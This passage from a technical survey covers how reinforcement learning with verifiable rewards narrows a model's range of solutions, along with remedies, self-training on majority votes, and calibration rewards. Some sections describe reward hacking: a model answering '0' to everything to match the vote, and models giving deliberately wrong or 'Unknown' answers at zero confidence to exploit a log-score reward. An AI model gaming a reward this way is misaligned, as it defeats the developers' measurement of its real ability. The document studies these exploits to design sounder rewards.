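The first 150 steps more than doubled accuracy on the test problems and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. Most of the loss in pass@256 came in the next 300 steps, which lowered it by another 4.4 points, or about 36 problems. Those steps raised accuracy by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems.

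Some training runs do not reduce pass@256. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, the models trained with three of them had slightly higher pass@256 than the starting model on the test problems, and all six models did on MATH500, an easier set. However, the GRPO figures come from step 150, and longer runs might have done worse.

Two simple fixes didn't work. The first raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output varied as much as the starting model's, but this closed only part of the gap. The second added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which left pass@1 about the same and greatly lowered pass@128.

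### Problems lost and gained

Training may enable a model to solve new problems while it loses the ability to solve others, so the drop in its total can understate how many it lost. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Yue and colleagues found that the starting model could solve 23, and the trained model could solve 19 of those and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model lost the ability to solve four and gained the ability to solve one.

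Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison on a much larger scale in *The Invisible Leash*, with questions from mathematics, science, logic, factual recall and programming. They counted a question as lost if only the starting model ever answered it correctly, and as gained if only the trained model did. In the comparisons below, each model had at least 1,024 attempts per question.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
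|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of this turnover is due to chance. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all of 1,000 attempts 37% of the time, so even two runs of the same model would differ. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. It could easily explain Phi-4's 23 losses and 16 gains, but not ProRL's 175 losses and 48 gains.

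ProRL is a telling case because its developers trained it for unusually long to expand what it could solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, it succeeded 96% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, its success rate rose from 28% with one attempt to 30% with 1,024, while the starting model's rose from 4% to 40%. On three other tasks, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried.

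Wu and colleagues also followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On one set of olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 after 30 steps. By step 300, the gains had fallen to 5 and the losses had risen to 61.

Imitation training on the same problems, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, kept or widened coverage on all six mathematics benchmarks, whereas DAPO narrowed it on four. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (41% to 36%), but imitation scored higher with 256 attempts (67% to 55%). Imitation can bring in solutions from outside the model, while an accuracy reward can only act on solutions the model produces.

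### Sharpening that outlasts the gains

Several studies from 2026 examine over-sharpening, in which training keeps concentrating a model's probability after its accuracy has stopped improving. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that standard training schedules continue well past the point where pass@1 on new problems levels off. Further updates still make the model more reliable on its training problems, but elsewhere they only narrow the range of correct solutions. Yue and colleagues' table shows the same pattern. If overtraining is the main cause of this narrowing, stopping earlier would avoid much of it without reducing accuracy on new problems.

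*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counts distinct kinds of correct solution, which pass@k does not, and finds fewer after training in 14 of 15 comparisons using Qwen2.5-3B. The largest drop was in Python programming, where the model could solve 73 of 128 new problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the harm is concentrated in problems that the starting model solves only occasionally. Sharpening is much safer when correct answers are already common. According to *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), counting solutions in samples can't detect a valid route that the model never starts. That paper therefore tests separately whether a model starts a route and whether it can finish the calculation once on it.

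Some studies are less careful. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma calls a test on Qwen3-14B "decisive" proof that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's existing abilities but does not expand them. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had 30 problems, so the drop in pass@64 equals one problem.

### Rare proofs and a perfect checker

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, ruled out lucky answers by using Lean, a language for formal proofs in which a program checks every step. They used GRPO to train the theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, and held back 200 theorems for testing. Training clearly raised the success rate when the model had up to 16 attempts per theorem. The advantage shrank with more attempts, and at the largest numbers, up to 512, the trained model did worse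 than the starting model.

Improving pass@512 requires raising the probability of proofs that the model finds only about once in 512 attempts. Suppose that training makes every correct proof 20% more likely. If the model proves a theorem in half its attempts, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60% and pass@512 stays at practically 100%. If it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

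He and colleagues tested whether GRPO favours correct proofs that were already likely. For 800 training theorems, they ranked the 32 attempts by how likely the starting model had been to write them, then checked which correct proofs had become more likely after training. Higher-ranked correct proofs had gained probability more often, and the lowest-ranked ones almost never had. They call this rank bias and suspect that it comes from the optimizer, since GRPO's formula doesn't favour likely proofs.

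Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, pays less for correct proofs that the model already tends to write. A wrong proof still gets 0. In a group of $G$ attempts, a correct one gets

$$r = 1 - 0.25\,\frac{G - \text{rank}}{G},$$

where the most likely attempt has rank 0. In a group of eight, the reward is 0.75 for the most likely attempt and 0.97 for the least likely. If those are the only two correct proofs, their advantages are +1.42 and +2.00, instead of +1.73 each.

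When nearly every attempt succeeds, the reward can make a correct proof less likely. Suppose 31 of 32 attempts are correct and the least likely one fails. The average reward is 0.84, so the most likely proof, which earns 0.75, gets a negative advantage. This may be why the number of distinct proofs fell at first and later recovered, while it only declined under the other methods. He and colleagues skip groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, so that training still depends on correctness.

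A second remedy is to take several training steps on the same batch. GRPO stops reinforcing a response once training on a batch has raised its probability by a set fraction, commonly 20%. The likely proofs reach this limit first, so the later steps act mostly on the unlikely ones. The drawback is that each extra step adds about 70 seconds to a batch that otherwise takes 190.

The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version proved during a single pass through them.

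| Version | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two steps per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two steps per batch | 8,065 |

The last three versions also had a KL penalty five times as strong, so the table alone doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward. In a separate run, the stronger penalty by itself kept pass@k from getting worse at large k but didn't improve it much over the starting model. The unlikeliness reward did improve pass@k at large k over the starting model, but scores with one or two attempts were slightly lower.

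He and colleagues then trained their best version on 11,000 theorems and compared it with DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained prover. With 128 attempts on the held-out theorems, the starting model proved 83.1%, DeepSeek's prover 87.5% and theirs 88.8%. On miniF2F, a standard benchmark, the figures were 49.2%, 51.2% and 50.6%. The new reward had no clear advantage at this scale. DeepSeek's prover also beat the starting model at 128 attempts, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that GRPO always narrows coverage.

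### Giving rare answers more weight

The unlikeliness reward ranks exact texts, so a proof can rank low because it uses an unusual idea or only because it gives its variables odd names. Other remedies differ mainly in what they treat as rare.

F-GRPO, from Plyusov and colleagues, multiplies every advantage in a group by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the share of correct responses and γ sets the strength. It does this without identifying which responses are rare. With γ = 1, a group with six of eight correct gets a quarter of its usual weight, and a group with two of eight correct gets three quarters. This shifts training away from problems the model already solves, where common solutions would otherwise keep becoming more likely.

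F-GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% with groups of eight. The untrained model scored 70.5%, so F-GRPO recovered nearly all the lost coverage but added none. It also raised pass@256 from 69.3% to 72.5% with DAPO and from 73.2% to 76.8% with CISPO, both variants of GRPO.

IPS-GRPO, from Sinha and colleagues, divides the reward for each answer by the answer's frequency in the group. Suppose that six of eight responses to the question about Germany's neighbours answer "France", one answers "Luxembourg" and one is wrong. Each "France" gets a reward of 1 / 0.75 = 1.33, and "Luxembourg" gets 1 / 0.125 = 8. Since the average reward is 2, the advantage is −0.29 for each "France", +2.60 for "Luxembourg" and −0.87 for the wrong answer. A correct answer loses probability when it is too common, so the model converges to giving equally good answers equal probability.

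Sinha and colleagues tested this on puzzles for which they could list every valid answer, and measured the share of those answers that each model produced. Their comparison included FlowRL, an earlier method designed to make each answer's probability proportional to its reward.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
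| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

FlowRL did no better than GRPO overall, though these results come from the developers of a competing method. IPS-GRPO also helped in a search for drug-like molecules. With 10,000 molecules to test, it found 1,580 that passed a strict quality threshold, while REINVENT, an established method, found 418.

These effects are much larger than any in mathematics, but the tasks suit the method. If a mathematics problem has one right number, every correct response gives the same answer, so dividing by that answer's frequency can't favour an unusual route to it. Sinha and colleagues found that the model still settled on a few routes to each outcome.

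The opposite problem arises when there are too many possible answers. In a group of 16, an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 will each appear once if they appear at all, so both get an estimated frequency of 1/16. *MIPS* (2026) instead estimates each answer's probability without relying on repeats within the group.

*Rewarding the Rare* (2026) tries to reward rare strategies directly. A language model groups the responses to each problem by overall strategy, ignoring differences in wording, and correct responses that use an uncommon strategy get a larger advantage. This grouping comes closest to what a mathematician would call different solutions, but it makes training depend on how that model classifies strategies.

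### Remedies compared on the same problems

Lochab and colleagues propose UCPO, a method meant to make all correct responses equally likely. It keeps the total advantage of the correct responses in a group the same but shifts some of it towards the less likely ones. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, and one is 20 times as likely as the other. Without UCPO, each has an advantage of +1.73. If UCPO shares half of the total equally and the other half in inverse proportion to probability, the likelier response gets +0.95 and the rarer one gets +2.52.

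Lochab and colleagues trained three models with UCPO and several alternatives on the same 10,000 problems. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@64, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. Pass@k training rewards the model for succeeding at least once in several attempts, and the entropy bonus favours responses in which the model was less certain of its next token.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek distilled 7B | DeepSeek distilled 1.5B |
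|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.1% / 68.4% | 47.4% / 79.7% | 41.8% / 74.8% |
| Pass@k training | 28.8% / 71.1% | 42.7% / 79.9% | 35.1% / 77.9% |
| Entropy bonus | 32.1% / 72.4% | 46.4% / 83.1% | 40.1% / 75.5% |
| F-GRPO | 31.8% / 71.6% | 46.7% / 81.2% | 39.1% / 77.4% |
| UCPO | 33.9% / 73.2% | 47.6% / 83.3% | 39.7% / 78.3% |

UCPO had the highest pass@64 on all three models and matched GRPO's pass@1 on two of them. F-GRPO lost 0.7 to 2.7 points of pass@1, whereas Plyusov and colleagues reported no loss in their own experiments.

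The averages depend heavily on a small number of problems. UCPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average across five benchmarks by 4.8 points, and 4.0 of those points came from two AIME sets of 30 problems each, where the model solved six more of the 60 problems. On the largest benchmark, which has 675 problems, the gain was 2.5 points, or 17 problems.

Higher pass@64 doesn't always mean more varied solutions. Lochab and colleagues measured the share of equations in a correct response that were absent from the other correct responses. It was 18% for both GRPO and the entropy bonus, and 22% for UCPO. Uncertainty about individual tokens is also a poor guide to variety. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's next-token predictions were more uncertain than its starting model's, yet its final answers varied much less.

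### Aiming at a chosen distribution

UCPO aims to make all correct answers equally probable. Lochab and colleagues defend this goal with a worst-case argument. If one of Germany's nine neighbours stopped counting as correct, a model that named all nine equally often would lose about 11% of its successes, while the filtered model, which says "France" 80% of the time, could lose 80%.

Kruszewski and colleagues aim for the filtered model instead. Their method, α-DPG, compares the filtered model's probability for each sampled response with the trained model's, and rewards responses that the trained model has come to neglect. Before a cap on very large values, the reward is

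$$\left(\frac{\text{filtered probability}}{\text{current probability}}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1.$$

Suppose the filtered model gives "France" a probability of 0.80 and "Luxembourg" 0.04, but training has changed these to 0.96 and 0.005. With α = 0.5, the reward is −0.09 for "France", +1.83 for "Luxembourg" and −1 for any wrong answer. As α approaches 1, the rewards for correct answers become nearly equal and the method behaves like ordinary training on an accuracy reward.

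In tests on Lean proofs, low values of α gave the highest pass@256 of any method that Kruszewski and colleagues tried, and high values gave the highest pass@1. No single setting gave both, so a developer has to decide how many attempts users will make. The method also needs an estimate of the starting model's success rate on each problem, which is hardest to get for problems the model seldom solves.

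*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* takes a simpler approach. It keeps the model close to its starting probabilities on problems where correct answers are rare, and sharpens its probabilities only on the others. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* uses replay, which trains the model again on earlier responses. Replay reversed the loss of solution types without reducing correctness, and outperformed eight other training methods across the five domains tested.

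### Lucky guesses, longer training and single answers

A large k gives a model many chances to be right by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would guess the right one at least once in 8,192 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. A model whose wrong answers are more scattered will be right by luck more often. With 8,192 attempts, ProRL's starting model solved 28 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and an earlier version of ProRL solved 25, but this difference is weak evidence of lost ability because lucky guesses could account for it.

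Yue and colleagues checked whether rare successes were due to luck by reading the reasoning behind them. Among 25 very hard school problems that each model had solved, the starting model had at least one valid derivation for 24 and the trained model for 23. On AIME 2024, the starting model had one in five of six clear cases and the trained model in four of six. So luck accounts for some successes, but probably not most. It can't explain the results in Lean, and it can't easily explain those in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests.

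Yue and colleagues concluded that the starting model limited what reinforcement learning could achieve in the models they tested, but left open whether more training could overcome this limit. The limit also depends on the number of attempts. A solution with a one-in-a-million chance is within the starting model's reach in principle, but would turn up in fewer than 1% of tests with 8,192 attempts. Training that made this solution common would appear to add a new ability, and would be just as useful as if it had.

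Some studies do find wider coverage. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes how training first concentrates on solutions the model already favours and then, if it continues long enough, begins to raise the probability of unlikely ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* also reports cases of wider coverage, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a planned sequence of problems can extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond its starting point.

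But longer training isn't reliably better. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) describes models collapsing onto a few strategies late in long runs, and Wu and colleagues' olympiad results got steadily worse over 300 steps. The studies use different models, problems and training lengths, so each finding may hold in its own setting.

The reward can also do more than make a model's likely answers more likely. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) compared training on correctness with training that only had this sharpening effect. Giving correctness more weight made a 4-billion-parameter model more accurate and more stable. By late 2026, AI systems had solved major open problems in mathematics, so any remaining limit on what they can solve still allows new discoveries. We can't tell from those successes how much came from reinforcement learning and how much from pretraining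 or very large numbers of attempts.

Someone who asks a question once and uses the reply may lose nothing from sharpening. ProRL's average single-attempt accuracy on mathematics rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, and this user never sees the solutions that disappeared. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out that trained models' advantage over their base models often shrinks when both get the same number of attempts. But many attempts help only people who can tell which one is right, such as a mathematician with a proof checker, a programmer with good tests or a chemist screening molecules.

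Developers have another reason to preserve a model's rare successes on hard problems, even if their users want only one answer. Without those successes, more of the model's GRPO groups will be entirely wrong when training continues, so it will have less to learn from.

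## Training on the model's own majority answer

An accuracy reward needs an answer key, and many questions don't have one. In 2025, Zuo and colleagues proposed test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the unlabelled questions it will be tested on. The model answers each question many times, and a program treats the most common answer as correct. Responses that give this answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Researchers call this a majority vote, although the winning answer may have well under half the votes.

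This method uses an accuracy reward but treats the answer the model gives most often as the correct one. Grading against the true answer would give every correct answer a reward of 1, however rare, but here a correct answer gets nothing unless it is the most common, so the reward itself encourages the model to drop it.

### Why the most common answer takes over

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that when a model is trained on its own majority answer, the probability of its most likely answer goes to 1, whether or not that answer is right. The proof assumes that the vote always picks the most likely answer, that each answer has its own logit, and that there is no KL penalty. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer W with probability 0.45, the correct answer C with probability 0.35, and other wrong answers with the remaining 0.20. Under these assumptions,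 training drives the probability of W toward 1 and the probability of C toward 0.

1. Only W earns a reward, so the expected reward is W's probability, 0.45.
2. The push on W's logit is therefore 0.45 × (1 − 0.45) = +0.248, and the push on C's is 0.35 × (0 − 0.45) = −0.158.
3. W becomes more likely, so it is still the mode at the next vote and earns the reward again.
4. W's probability keeps rising until it reaches 1.

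The last step needs more care than Zhang and colleagues give it. They argue that the logarithm of W's probability always rises and can't exceed 0, so it must converge to 0. But a rising quantity can level off below its ceiling. The rate of increase closes the gap:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln p_W = p_W\Big[(1-p_W)^2 + \sum_{k\neq W} p_k^2\Big].$$

Since $p_W$ never falls below 0.45, this rate is at least $0.45\,(1-p_W)^2$, which reaches zero only when $p_W$ is 1.

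If the other wrong answers count as a single answer, C falls to about 5.6% when W reaches 90%, and to 0.5% when W reaches 99%. The average reward rises from 0.45 towards 1, so the training curve looks like steady progress. On this question, however, reward accuracy, the share of responses whose reward matches their correctness, falls from 20% to zero. If C had started at 45% instead, the same steps would have taken it to 100%.

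A model can also exploit the vote directly. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem earns the full reward, because its answers always match the majority.

### How early votes decide the winner

A vote over a finite sample doesn't always pick the model's most likely answer. With 64 responses, C would win the first vote about 18% of the time, and training would then make C more likely. A few such votes early on could permanently make C the most likely answer.

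Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how likely this is. If each answer has its own logit and two answers start close together, well ahead of the rest, the chance that the runner-up wins is approximately

$$\Phi^c\!\left(\frac{\text{initial lead}}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

The initial lead is the difference between the two logits, which is ln(0.45/0.35) = 0.25 in the example. η is the step size, and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. $\Phi^c$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds the number in brackets.

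In one simulation with groups of eight responses, the answer that started second won 30% of runs, as the formula predicts. Doubling the initial lead or cutting the step size to a quarter would lower this to about 15%. Smaller steps therefore make the initial leader more likely to win, even when it is wrong. When several answers start close to a tie, the predicted winner is the one with the highest logit after independent normal noise is added to each starting logit. Three answers tied for first at the start should therefore each win a third of runs.

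In a real network, answers share parameters, so changing one answer's logit also changes the others. Hwang and colleagues measure these links with a matrix called a kernel. Training usually lowers the logits of the trailing answers, which also lowers whichever of the top two answers is more strongly linked to them, so the runner-up can be more likely to win. When they left this effect out, they had to make the step size 12 to 40 times larger to fit the results.

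Researchers tested the full kernel law on three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, with 500 ten-option questions for each model. For the smallest Qwen model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions. Predictions made before training had Brier scores 0.057 to 0.084 better than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. In the sets that they kept training after an answer reached 95%, no other answer overtook it in any of 1,792 cases. The tests covered only single-letter answers, so the law may not hold for long written reasoning.

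### Evidence of harm

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while three models trained on their own majority answers. Across two mathematics benchmarks, the models got worse on 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that they had previously failed. Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems.

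These categories aren't symmetrical, because the 0.7% leaves out problems the model already solved sometimes and then solved more reliably. Those gains were large enough to raise the same Llama model's overall accuracy on MATH-500 from 43.9% to 52.1%. Average accuracy can therefore hide large losses on individual problems.

On the problems that Llama got wrong by the end of training, the correct answer received about 58% of votes early on and almost none by the final third. Some of that drop comes from how Lin and colleagues selected these problems, which was by their final result. But problems that got worse rarely recovered, which fits the lock-in that Hwang and colleagues describe.

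In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether the rewards were correct. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model training on MATH-500, reward accuracy fluctuated, starting at 94.67% and ending at 94.21%. In the last 15 updates, 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong answers.

A reward accuracy of 94% makes the vote look more accurate than it is, because when the vote picks a wrong answer, all the other wrong answers still correctly get 0. On harder problems, reward accuracy was much lower, at 61% for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024.

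Shen and colleagues also found that a set of 32 responses often contained a correct answer that the vote missed, and these answers received no reward. After majority-vote training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 77.5% of one set of competition problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 92.5% after training with true labels. Training with true labels can also narrow the range of problems a model solves in many attempts, but majority-vote training did much worse here.

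### Why wrong votes can still help

In an experiment by Zuo and colleagues, TTRL raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's majority answers on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. What the model learned on some problems must have helped it with others, because just making each question's most common answer more common could never correct a wrong majority.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by noting that all the questions in a batch change the same parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and the damage depends on how the errors from many wrong labels add up.

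The sum of 100 errors of equal size is about ten times as large as one error if they point in unrelated directions, and 100 times as large if they all point the same way. Correct labels tend to share a direction, so in a large batch their combined effect can outweigh many unrelated errors.

Wilson and colleagues used the same responses from five models to compare updates based on majority votes with updates based on true labels. They estimated the cosine between the two average updates, which is 1 when the directions are identical. The estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013, with values above 1 possible because of sampling error. For one Llama model, the margin of error extended down to 0.92.

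For 76 questions from one batch, the majority answer was wrong. The majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, almost entirely because of the other questions in the batch.

Wilson and colleagues corrupted true labels to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the rewards left the direction of the update unchanged. But the update lost its original direction when they flipped the same share by a common rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones.

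The comparison measures cosines only on questions whose sampled responses included both right and wrong answers, 164 of 256 in one batch. This omission is important because when every response is wrong, the true answer key gives no update, but a majority vote still rewards the most common mistake.

The two training methods also didn't produce equally good models, even though their directions matched at each checkpoint. Training with true labels led to higher majority accuracy on new problems, while majority-vote training mainly made single answers more consistent.

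Much of the disagreement with Lin and colleagues probably comes from the training conditions. Wilson and colleagues used large batches from a broad set of problems, and they expect majority votes to fail when questions share a misconception or when training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate. Test-time training often does repeat questions. Hwang and colleagues mostly trained on one question at a time, so no other questions could offset a wrong label. When 64 questions shared an update, the initially most common answer prevailed 68% of the time, compared with 83% when the model trained on each question alone.

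In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach a similar conclusion from 58 studies of faulty rewards. Random reward errors mostly slow learning, but errors that reward wrong answers a model can learn to produce can cause collapse. Rewarding a model for answering "0" to everything is an error of the second kind.

Even so, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence consistently helped at first and then did harm. When the harm began depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness. Training on small datasets avoided this collapse, even when all the initial majority answers were wrong. This is consistent with the damage that Lin and colleagues found, because a model can settle on wrong answers to a few dozen problems without getting worse at mathematics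 in general.

### Corrections and what they need

Lin and colleagues' remedy, TTRL-Guard, needs no labels. It tracks how often the winning answer to each question changes, gives less weight to unstable votes, and gives a small reward to common runner-up answers. It also skips many updates on questions that were once contested but now have a dominant answer. TTRL-Guard cut the share of problems on which the Llama model got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. But a changing vote shows only that the answer is contested, so the method can't identify which answer is right.

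*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the vote only to choose an answer to check. A program tries to prove that answer correct in Lean, and responses that match it earn a reward of 1 only if the proof succeeds. If the proof fails, the majority answer loses reward and the more common of the remaining answers gain it.

Suppose that out of 20 responses, nine give the wrong answer W, seven give the correct answer C, and four give different wrong answers, and Lean can't prove W. With the penalty strength set to 1, each W gets −0.25, each C gets +0.30 and each of the others gets +0.03. The rule therefore favors the correct answer even though fewer responses gave it. But a proof attempt can also fail on a correct answer, and the same rule would then penalize a correct majority and reward a wrong runner-up.

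In tests on three models, JURY-RL had about the same single-attempt accuracy as training with true labels, and higher pass@k. The method works only for problems that a program can translate faithfully into Lean, since a valid proof of a mistranslated problem doesn't verify the answer to the original. Gupta and Joshi cite a translate-and-prove pipeline with a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six accepted answers were wrong.

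TRUER instead needs some questions with known answers, which Shen and colleagues use to train a second model, the rectifier, to score solutions. This training gives extra weight to solutions whose answer is common but wrong or uncommon but correct. The rectifier's reward is based on the squared gap between its score and the correct label, as in the Brier score. When the main model is later trained without labels, the rectifier checks the most common answer and, if it rejects that one, the second most common. If it rejects both, every response gets a reward of 0 and the main model learns nothing from that question.

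On the same 92,160 responses, TRUER made 3,365 reward errors and majority voting made 5,100. TRUER rewarded 73% fewer wrong answers but withheld the reward from correct answers more often. Single-attempt accuracy was higher with TRUER than with majority voting in all nine configurations tested.

The larger rectifier produced larger gains. For Qwen3-1.7B, a rectifier of the same size added 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of competition problems, while one with 4 billion parameters added 3.3 and 4.6. TRUER may therefore help much less when no stronger model is available to serve as the rectifier.

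Another approach is to create practice questions whose answers are known from the start. In *SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026), a model that handles both text and images writes a question and its answer, then generates an image to fit them. Fine-tuning on these examples improved results on 17 benchmarks by an average of 6.4%, compared with 0.6% for majority-vote training. The method needs a model that can produce images accurate enough to support the chosen answers.

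## Rewarding stated confidence

A model that always gives its likeliest answer leaves the reader unable to tell whether that answer had a 95% or a 35% chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to write down a confidence after each answer and reward it for both. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If the stated confidence is $c$, and $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

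$$z - (c - z)^2.$$

The first term is the accuracy reward and the second is a Brier score for the stated confidence. At a confidence of 80%, the total reward is 0.96 for a correct answer and -0.64 for a wrong one.

### Why an answer earns at most p²

Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Its expected reward is

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only if the model states $c = p$, so stating this confidence is best for any given answer and earns $p^2$. For the comment that 60% of annotators call angry, 30% sarcastic and 10% joking, "angry" earns at most 0.36, "sarcastic" 0.09 and "joking" 0.01. The model therefore does best to answer "angry" every time, as it would under an accuracy reward, but also to state 60% confidence.

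RLCR also suppresses the other labels about as fast as an accuracy reward does. For a model that starts by matching the annotators and states honest confidences, RLCR's average pushes on the three logits are +0.070, −0.046 and −0.023, compared with +0.084, −0.048 and −0.036 for an accuracy reward.

The RLCR reward is closely linked to confidence targets, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out the link in general form. Suppose the model faces the same question at every target $t$ from 0 to 1, answers whenever $c$ is above $t$, and otherwise abstains. If each score is weighted by $2(1-t)$, the weighted scores add up to exactly the RLCR reward. Stating 60% therefore amounts to answering at every target below 60% and abstaining at every target above it.

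### Scores that reward a deliberate mistake

Not every proper score can replace the Brier score. With the log score, a correct answer earns $1 + \ln c$ and a wrong one earns $\ln(1-c)$. For a given answer, the model still maximizes its expected reward by stating its true confidence. But an answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct now earns 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or about −0.07, on average. The model can do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which earns 0 and is perfectly calibrated but useless.

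The table gives the expected reward for an honest report. The third column counts the Brier term twice.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier term doubled | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the log score, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward on average than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. With the Brier term doubled, the threshold is 50%. Both rewards therefore implicitly set a confidence target that the developer may not have intended.

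To avoid this, a correct answer must never earn less than a wrong one given with the same confidence. Under RLCR, the correct answer earns $2c$ more, which is never negative. Under the log score, the difference is $1 + \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, which is negative when $c$ is below about 27% and falls without limit as $c$ approaches zero. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper score works if the reward for correctness is large enough. With the log score, no fixed reward is large enough unless something limits how low $c$ can go.

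They tested the exploit on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time. With the log score, it gave the invalid answer on nearly every question, and its accuracy fell to zero. But on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the model didn't exploit the log score. Its accuracy there was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% with the Brier score.

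Tan and colleagues did find the exploit on ordinary datasets, using the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The first three columns cover questions from a version of HotpotQA with some passages removed, and the last covers medium-difficulty problems from the mathematics dataset DeepMath.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
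| Brier term doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Log score, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 40.6% |

With the doubled Brier term, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the hidden target predicts. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The last row shows that a log score can be safe in practice if its weight is small enough. At a weight of 0.19, a correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one at any confidence above about 0.5%.

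On BigMath, a different mathematics dataset, neither flawed reward caused a collapse. A developer could therefore test a flawed reward on one dataset, see nothing wrong, and lose most of the correct answers on another.

### What RLCR does to accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and, separately, on 15,000 mathematics problems. They used GRPO without the KL penalty or division by the standard deviation. Each table cell gives accuracy, then the calibration gap.

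| Version | HotpotQA | Six other tasks | Mathematics | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
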